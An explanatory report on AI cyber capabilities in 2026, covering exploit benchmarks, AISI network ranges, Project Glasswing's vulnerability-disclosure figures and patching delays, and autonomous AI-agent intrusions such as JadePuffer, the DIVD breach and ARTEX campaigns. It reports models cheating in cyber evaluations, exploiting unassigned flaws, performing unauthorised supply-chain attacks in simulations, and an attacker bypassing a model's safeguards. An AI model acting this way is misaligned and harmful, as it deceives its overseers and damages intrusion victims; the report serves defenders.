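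Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is also much smaller than on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12. The comparison calls for caution because Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests itself, and people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped write the study. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions.

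The agents also exploited flaws they had not been assigned. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 cases where it retrieved the hidden text, and GPT-5.5 in 90 of 210. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it gave up on the assigned flaw and looked for another by reading the code or, a few times, by fuzzing. In these runs the agents both found and exploited a flaw, whereas in 2024 GPT-4 had rarely managed an exploit without a description of the flaw. However, the programs were known to be vulnerable and were often out of date.

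All these scores come from models with their safety filters switched off for approved research. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task. The scores therefore measure what the model can do, not what a criminal with an ordinary account could have got it to do.

### A simulated company network

AISI tested whole intrusions on The Last Ones, a cyber range with four subnetworks and around 20 machines. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no passwords. It has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

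Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, though Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10, from AISI's first report on that model. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. In April, Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office part of that network.

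Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the version that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. If so, AISI first tested a weaker version than the one already in use, and the rise from three successes to six does not show that the model improved between April and May. This would also explain why some people thought GPT-5.5 had caught up, since they were comparing it with the weaker version. With only ten attempts each, though, the difference between three and six could be chance.

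The range leaves out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. It has no active defenders and no tools to detect or block the agent, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The network contains a route to the goal, and the agent starts inside it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason for caution.

 

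Results also depend on how much computing a model can use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, per attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper that introduced both ranges, compared seven earlier models and found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview was also still improving at the limit, so an attacker with the money for more tokens might do better than 3 or 6 out of 10.

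An AI agent reached the first stage of maturity for intrusions when it finished this range in April 2026. This was eight months after DARPA's second contest for repair systems and almost ten years after its first. Supervised agents had already attacked real victims in 2025.

### How fast the feasible tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimates how long a task models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. It looks for the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, the answer was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown from $H_0$ to

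$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time $d$ at eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, but leaves open whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump.

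The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The tasks are a bigger problem. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer be used to find the model's limit. Most of the shorter tasks also have estimated rather than measured times.

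AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models, but this limits the performance of the newer ones. It later tried much larger budgets on tests that also covered software engineering, mathematics and other subjects. The Decoder reports that the doubling time was 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days on a smaller budget. These figures are not specific to cyber tasks, but they show how much a doubling time depends on the token budget.

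### Who got the model first

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks as partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, which brought the total to about 50. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

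Glasswing's stated aim was to let the people responsible for important software find and repair its flaws before models like this became common. Cheng and colleagues write that the model's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic was most worried that the model could turn flaws into partial exploits and then combine these into a complete attack. In May they expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months. Because the skills for finding flaws and exploiting them had arrived together, Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders a head start by restricting who could use the model.

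OpenAI, by contrast, made GPT-5.5 generally available. It relied on filters to stop ordinary users from writing exploits with the model, and removed the filters for approved researchers.

### Schneier's objection

Bruce Schneier objected that other models can also find flaws, which would make Mythos Preview less exceptional than its launch suggested. The evidence mostly supports him on finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is only partial support, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already located is easier than searching a whole program for it.

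The download tool curl is a better test, because its developers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations and found 142% more in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

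The results for exploit writing are different. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. ExploitBench shows the same gap more clearly. Being able to write exploits also helps a model find flaws, because it can prove that a suspected flaw is real. Curl's developers and Cloudflare both noticed that there were few false alarms.

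So Schneier's objection weakens the claim that Mythos Preview transformed the search for flaws, but it does much less to weaken Anthropic's reason for restricting the model, which rested largely on exploits. If older models were already good at finding flaws, attackers could use them too, and restricting Mythos Preview did not take that ability away. It is harder to tell from this evidence how well any of these models repairs the flaws it finds, because only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it tests detecting attacks rather than writing patches.

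### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. On a set of complete attack scenarios from the testing company Irregular, it finished 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reorganised Glasswing into three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and added newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

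Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's filters, were also catching up. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber risk in its safety framework. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement. The company had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. AISI's test of Astra, published on 28 September, found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain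 attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

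## April to November 2026: flaws found faster than they are fixed

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic published a first count of the results. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. A finding protects users only once they install a patch for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a figure for every step in that process except installation.

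| Step | Flaws rated high or critical | Share of the step before | Lost or still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 | | |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% | 72% |
| Found to be real | 1,587 | 91% | 9% |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | 33% | 67% |
| Patched | 75 | 14% | 86% |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Maintainers had patched 75 of the 6,202 findings, or 1.2%. The model's mistakes account for little of the shortfall. The checkers, most of them from six outside security firms, rejected only 9% of the 1,752 findings they examined, though they lowered many of the ratings, and only 1,094 (62%) were still rated high or critical afterwards. The other unpatched findings were waiting for a check, for Anthropic to send a report, or for a maintainer to act on one.

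The 33% is approximate because the 530 flaws reported to maintainers are not all among the 1,587. Of the 530, 175 went unchecked to maintainers who had asked to receive findings that way, so only about 355 had been checked first. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

Anthropic attributes the small number of patches partly to timing, since most reports were still within the 90 days that coordinated disclosure allows. It may also have missed patches that maintainers didn't announce. But it concedes that maintainers were overloaded, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. It says a high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. That average is probably too low, because it covers only completed patches and leaves out the 455 flaws that were still open.

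### Two counts of the same fixes

Anthropic keeps two public records of its open-source work, a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a *hash*, a code computed from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it lets Anthropic prove later that it had already found it. Anthropic adds the project's name only when the private disclosure period ends.

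In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 ledger entries marked as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In his update of 9 November, he counted 217 (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*). These were 0.8% and 0.6% of all findings. The dashboard's figures differ somewhat. Those for May come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the September figure from Garrity, and the latest from Anthropic (2026).

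| All severities | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings by the models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

By the count on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had patched 12% of the 5,087 reports they had received by 2 November, up from 6% of the 1,596 sent by 22 May. These reports are a fairer basis for a repair rate than the 37,966 findings, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the findings as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the models produced, before anyone checked it.

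Garrity noticed in September that the two records differed, and suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and hardly reviewed it. The ledger does look less complete, since VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE entries credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Part of the gap may come from the delay before Anthropic reveals an entry's details.

The choice of record matters because VulnCheck bases its claim that fixes have stalled on the ledger, which gained only 15 fixes between the two analyses, while the dashboard gained 208. Patches had been arriving at a steady rate of about 100 a month since May. Growth in findings sped up, from about 3,100 between May and September to about 11,800 in the following two months.

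Even in the more favourable record, most of the early reports have no known fix. The 90-day period for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May ended in August. If all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, which is very unlikely, 61% would still have had no patch in November. Some of the reports were duplicates or false alarms, but lack of time can no longer be the main reason so many have no patch.

VulnCheck also points to 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic's glossary applies that label only when two of the company's own entries describe the same flaw, so the increase is not evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. Garrity nevertheless takes it as confirmation of his warning that they would do so while Anthropic's reports waited. The risk is real, and in September he had found 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported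 them.

Garrity's doubts about Anthropic's "true positive rate", the share of checked findings that turn out to be real, are partly right. The rate had risen to 94.2% even as duplicates and withdrawals piled up, which is possible because it deliberately includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. That also makes it a weak measure of usefulness, and Anthropic itself calls the number of patches more reliable. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), written for the German site KIberblick, compared VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard and likewise judged that part of the criticism holds and part misreads the figures.

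### What the partners found in their own software

The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own programs and quietly fix, as Cornelißen points out. In October Anthropic published a survey of partners, who had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the news outlet CNA, while Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found 5,500 between April and October. Only 33 organisations supplied figures, and more than 9,300 patches were out, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. That is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws.

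This 7% and the 12% for open source are percentages of different things, so comparing them does not show that volunteers are faster. The 12% is a share of reports sent, many of them unchecked, while the 7% is a share of flaws that the partners had verified themselves. One patch can fix several flaws, and the press accounts do not show whether every organisation that counted its flaws also counted its patches.

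Neither figure represents Glasswing as a whole. Outsiders can inspect the open-source record, but it covers only about 4% of the verified flaws. The other 96% come from companies that have their own security staff and whose numbers outsiders cannot check. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because so few partners answered, but the 33 that did may have had the most to report.

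### Where the time goes

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), by the lead developer of the open-source project curl, describes how the project handled security reports when it was receiving three or four a week. A team of seven maintainers examined each report and dismissed most of them quickly. If a report was valid, they worked with the reporter to understand the flaw, set its severity and draft a patch.

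Many earlier AI-written reports were inventions, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, partly because of these inventions. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had almost disappeared by spring. Within a few months, hundreds of mostly accurate reports took their place, all involving AI to some extent. These are harder to deal with because a maintainer can't dismiss an accurate report at a glance.

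The first job is to reproduce the problem. AI has made this easier, since reports now usually include an input that triggers the flaw. The maintainer still has to read hundreds of lines of repetitive explanation and work out what the program was supposed to do. Stenberg (2026) estimates in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that assessing each report takes hours to days.

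Maintainers then have to check for duplicates, because many people run similar tools on the same code and find the same flaws. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that projects could receive reports of the same flaw several days running. Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, argues that keeping such flaws secret makes no sense because someone else could publish them the next day. Curl now handles minor vulnerabilities in public too. The large number of reports has thus begun to change coordinated disclosure, at least for flaws that anyone with a good model can find.

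Anthropic added to this problem. In October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). On 2 November its dashboard showed 3,225. Anthropic says the total fell because many of the reports duplicated its other findings and because it stopped counting some it had withdrawn. If the two figures count the same thing, about a third of the unchecked reports should not have been sent, and reviewers might have caught many of them.

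The maintainer then has to judge how serious the flaw is, which depends on whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and what the program's developers promise its users. Models are poor at this. By Garrity's count, among the findings in the September ledger that had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Stenberg notes that human reporters often misjudge severity too. But overrated reports are particularly harmful in a long queue because they delay more urgent ones.

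Writing the patch may be the shorter part of the work. Stenberg writes that curl's fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw, but Anthropic reports that maintainers asked it to slow down because they wanted more time to design patches. These accounts can both be true, because curl has a team that knows the code very well, and some of its members sell support for it, while other projects have fewer people and less money. In either case, the patch must remove the flaw without breaking anything that other programs rely on.

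A finished patch then waits for a release. Curl 8.23.0, released on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the project brought the release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw. Without that flaw, users would have waited longer for the other 21 fixes.

Checking AI findings now costs far more than producing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having an engineer review them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Half an hour is well below the hours or days that curl needs.

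### Unchecked reports and the OSS Scanner

By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 findings and had reviewed only about 6,000. On 8 October it launched the OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up and sends the maintainers the results without human review. The idea came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. A fuzzer reports crashes it has observed, but Anthropic warned that some of its model's reports could be incorrect or invalid, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

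The first argument for the service is that a flaw waiting in Anthropic's queue is no safer than one nobody has found. VulnCheck itself had warned in June that attackers might discover such flaws first. Maintainers also know their own code, so they can sometimes check a report faster than an outside firm. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports, including unreviewed ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. If a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away.

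In a test of an early version of the scanner, penetration testers examined 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They accepted 85, judged 11 to be real but duplicates, and rejected one. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. An unchecked report has no 90-day deadline.

The argument against the service is that it passes the work of checking its findings to people who were already short of time. Curl joined at the end of October, and on 5 November it received a single e-mail reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium and the other 44 as low. Stenberg (2026) published the maintainers' verdicts on 18 November in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

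| Curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| An ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

VulnCheck had used an interim count to question Anthropic's true positive rate. At that point, curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as vulnerabilities and left nine undecided. In the final count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, close to the 94.2% on the dashboard. Only five identified a vulnerability, because the scanner was bad at judging whether the mistakes it found in the code mattered to security.

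Curl may be a harsh test. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Scans with other AI tools had also led it to merge 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). The easier flaws were therefore probably gone, and a less examined program might have yielded more serious ones.

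The reports still took up the team's time. Thirteen days after they arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open, and most of the 45 concerned problems no user had run into. Stenberg says the project joined willingly and that others would probably have reported the same flaws anyway. But he also says it may reconsider if the findings stay this trivial.

The trade seems reasonable for a team like curl's or OpenSSL's, as long as the team can leave. The service does less for projects with nobody to spare. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports, so the projects that most need help stay in the slower queue.

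### Companies that fix their own code

A company that scans its own software avoids many of these delays. Anthropic's Claude Security looks for vulnerabilities in business customers' code and proposes fixes. Anthropic reports that in the three weeks after the tool's public test began, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By comparison, open-source maintainers patched about 100 of Anthropic's findings a month.

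Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the fixing. A company's own programmers are paid to fix its code, already have access to it, and can change it without waiting for an outsider's report or negotiating over publication. If the company runs the service itself, as a bank runs its website, they can put the new version online and protect every customer at once.

The 2,100 patched flaws show that organisations can act on AI findings quickly when they control the code, but the count is a poor measure of how much risk they removed. A firm that fixes 700 trivial flaws a week may be little safer, and Anthropic does not say how serious the patched flaws were, how many flaws the tool reported or whether anyone outside the companies checked the patches.

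In August Anthropic added the stronger Mythos 5 to Claude Security and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund consists of credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for a model to search code and perhaps to sort reports or draft fixes. But the projects lack maintainers to read the results, and it is not clear that credits can pay for them.

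### How good the machine-written patches are

There is no independent assessment of the quality of the customers' 2,100 patches or the partners' 9,300. The most careful measurement is still Zhang and colleagues' review of patches for the flaws in DARPA's contest, in which experts rejected many patches that had passed every automatic test. Models have improved a good deal since then.

Stenberg, who maintains curl, has described newer patches but gives no success rate. Several of the OSS Scanner's 45 reports included a proposed fix. He writes that a few were almost exactly what the project needed, but more commonly a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. In May he had said that patches from AI tools in general were often incomplete and that a developer had to check and adjust them. Most AI-assisted reports that curl receives contain no fix.

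This is one demanding project's experience, and a company with simpler code and better tests might accept far more machine-written patches. For curl, however, even perfect patches would save only part of the work. If assessment takes hours to days and the fix is usually quick, the queue will shrink mainly when someone automates judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how much it matters, which is the part of the job current models do worst.

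### From a released patch to a protected machine

All the counts so far stop at the release of a patch. Anthropic says that "patched" on its dashboard does not guarantee that many people have installed the fix. The makers of products that contain curl or SQLite often have to release new versions too.

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study called the Data Breach Investigations Report. In the 2026 edition, the median time that organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days, according to The Costa Rica News. The report analyses breaches from 2025, so the slowdown began before Glasswing, and AI models of this strength can't have caused it. The extra patches of 2026 therefore reached organisations that were already falling behind.

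Stenberg's slides give examples of the increase in patches in spring 2026: Chrome fixed 127 security flaws instead of the usual 30, Apple at least 52 instead of 20, and Oracle at least 450. The work of installing patches does not grow in the same proportion, because one update can contain hundreds of fixes, as Firefox 150 did. A browser can also update itself overnight, but the hospital's image server can't. If the server's maker releases updates more often, the hospital must test more often or skip some updates.

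A set of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, shows how little time organisations can have to patch before attackers act. A researcher found the flaws with the help of AI in October 2026, after they had been in the code for more than ten years. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October, four days after a cloud company detected an attempt to exploit them. An organisation that began patching on the day of the release and kept to Verizon's median pace would have finished on 3 December.

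## May to November 2026: intrusions with little or no human direction

Slow patching is more dangerous when attackers can try known flaws on every exposed machine with little effort. During 2026, criminals and spies began to use AI agents for this work. In the 2025 operation that Anthropic called GTG-1002, people still approved each exploit before use. In several of the 2026 cases, people seem to have picked the victim, started the agent and left most of the rest to it.

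The change was quick, since as late as January 2026 the security company Trend Micro found that criminal use of AI still faced hard practical limits. For instance, malicious programs that use a language model to generate new code stop working as soon as the model's provider revokes their access key. The company called these programs innovative but not yet reliable enough to replace proven methods.

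### May: a zero-day exploit built with AI

In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes was built with AI. The report helps date when attackers began using AI to write such exploits, but it is weak evidence of autonomy, because a person can direct a model closely while it writes an exploit and then carry out the intrusion by hand. Outsiders also can hardly check Google's judgement about how the code was written.

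Google has also described PROMPTSPY, a malicious program that uses a model to interpret the state of the victim's machine and generate suitable commands. Google sees such programs as a sign that attackers are moving towards autonomous operations. The programs use a model during the attack as well as in preparing it, but they still depend on access to that model, which Trend Micro had identified as a weak point.

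### July: JadePuffer

On 1 July the security company Sysdig published its analysis of a ransomware attack by an intruder it named JadePuffer. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer*, Sysdig considers this the first publicly documented case in which an agent, not a person, scouted the victim's systems, stole passwords, spread to other machines, set up lasting access and encrypted the data. The intruder got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent then took over one of the victim's live databases and encrypted it for extortion.

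People still had a part in the attack. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the agent as autonomous "after initial deployment", and ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* points out that the operation still needed a human in the loop. OffSeq's *JadePuffer*, which is weaker evidence because it is a second-hand summary, says a person chose the target and later negotiated the ransom. If that is right, the agent did the work between those two steps, which would put the attack near the top of the scale of autonomy.

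The attack was technically unremarkable. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) attributes its success to the agent chaining known weaknesses, so ordinary patching might have prevented it. The account comes from a single security firm. On 7 July, six days after Sysdig published, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers would soon be capable of "fully autonomous attacks operating across the complete intrusion lifecycle", according to Assured (2026). The agency evidently still considered such attacks a near-future threat.

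In a less certain case from the same month, the threat intelligence firm Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found exposed files suggesting that attackers had left an agent running unattended inside the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Aviatrix, a security vendor, reports that the files pointed to several compromised systems and an attempt to reach personnel records going back to 2012. The agent started work after the attackers had got in. The ministry has not confirmed the break-in.

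In September, Google reported another case from earlier in the year. Attackers took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. NDTV adds that they used an AI coding chatbot with instructions prepared in advance, so people had shaped the agent's method even if they did not direct each step.

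### September: the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

The best-documented attack hit the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that finds software flaws and warns the people affected. On the evening of 21 September an attacker got in through two zero-days in Zammad, the institute's helpdesk software. WATTBA's *AI-agent kaapte binnen 1,3 seconde een beheerderssessie bij DIVD* (2026) summarises the full reconstruction that DIVD and the security firm Merlon published on 25 November. Merlon knows of hardly any other fully public investigation of an attack with AI agents.

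The attacker used ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing. Its user supplies a target and a language model, and the agent then chooses each step itself. When an administrator logged in to Zammad, the agent took over the session within 1.3 seconds, and soon afterwards the attacker had the highest rights on the server. The attacker was inside for about 26 hours, and in that time the agent wrote 990 small scripts. DIVD thinks a person would have written a few dozen at most.

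Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes the institute calling the attack "loud and very very messy". At one point the agent ran two kinds of attack at once, and one spoiled the other. It also filled its scripts with explanatory comments, which made the investigators' work easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, the agent used some of these comments to justify its actions and explain why they were not really phishing.

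DIVD takes the notes as evidence that an agent was at work, because a human attacker would not bother to write them. The notes are better evidence than the pace of requests Anthropic relied on in 2025, because an ordinary script does not write new justifications for its actions.

Less is known about the person behind the attack. Somebody chose the target and the model, but investigators have not identified the model. According to an early account, Clubic's *Une IA autonome s'introduit chez des experts en cybersécurité*, the attacker used a flaw to get in and only then handed over to the agent. It is not clear whether a person or the agent found the two zero-days. An agent that found two unknown flaws and used them in a live break-in would be far more capable than one that started from access someone else had prepared.

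The attacker took the titles of about 41,000 helpdesk tickets and nearly 49,000 e-mail addresses, 4,121 of which belonged to individuals. DIVD believes that no details of undisclosed vulnerabilities were stolen, though the attacker could reach some old e-mails about vulnerabilities and lists of vulnerable systems. The institute had divided its network into separate sections, which kept the attacker from getting further into it.

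DIVD's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but 19 hours passed before anyone acted. That delay is consistent with DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, opening its case on 22 September. Closing off all access took another nine hours. An intruder working at human speed would also have had most of a day, although the headline was about the 1.3 seconds.

### August to November: ARTEX and similar toolkits

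ARTEX had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, as a tool for authorised tests. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how ARTEX divides an operator's objective into smaller tasks for specialised agents, which run existing security tools and use the results to choose their next steps. The operator can watch on a dashboard and intervene. An attack can therefore run with almost no human direction, but the use of ARTEX in an attack does not show how closely a person supervised it.

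The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Various kinds of attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in sectors from banking to healthcare. Some went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. They mostly connected it to the Flash models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and showed no visible safeguards when a request looked like a penetration test. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four operations.

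| Attacker | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with China | More than 2,250 customer environments, reached through the backup service ConnectWise | At least 162 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| Seven suspects under arrest in South Korea | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
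| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

Where the number of attempts is known, only a small share led to confirmed break-ins, about 7% for Storm-0940 and under 5% for Vapor Panda. These low rates matter little when agents can simply try the next organisation.

Some news reports confused attempted break-ins with successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* write that the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers, while NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports only attempted sign-ins. The FBI's statement of 17 November supports the smaller claim, since it refers to "attempted authentication", as quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). The Vanguard USA also reports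 that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Like iAfrica, it cites the security company CrowdStrike, so the higher figure may also include failed attempts.

The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The security company Check Point's research team found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard, 1,608 of which were publicly accessible during its November investigation. Some of these systems presumably belong to legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

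Revoking the key an agent uses to access its AI model can still stop the agent, but attackers can replace that key with a stolen one. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to commercial AI models, according to The Vanguard USA. The stolen keys then provided access to the models that searched for more keys.

According to Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent*, Google reported on 30 October that it had found several of ARTEX's competitors, including CAIRN and PentAGI, in real intrusions.

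The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. A Belgian case fits that warning, though the attacker used different tools. Between 6 and 15 November, an attacker using the name BabidiGhost stole data on up to 1.2 million residents of 82 Flemish municipalities. Investigators rated the attacker's technical knowledge as rather low, according to 444.hu's *Egy amatőr hacker 1,2 millió belga lakos adatait lopta el AI segítségével* (2026). The attacker bypassed the weak safeguards of a DeepSeek model and connected it to an AI assistant. The assistant wrote the code that exploited known flaws in old software and copied out the data, and it blocked only 41 of 5,800 commands.

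The victims' poor security also helped the attacker. The data was stored unencrypted on a single supplier's server. The Brussels Times' *Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* identifies the supplier as the software company Inovim. The same attacker targeted more than 50 other organisations in Belgium, France and Switzerland, including banks and insurers. The attacker failed to get into those that required a second proof of identity besides a password, restricted where users could log in from and ran checks on their servers.

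### November: exploit_agent

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, made the strongest claim of the year. Google's analysts found a system they call exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system linked several agents to commercial and locally run language models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that the agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw that the patch removed, drafted an exploit and ran it.

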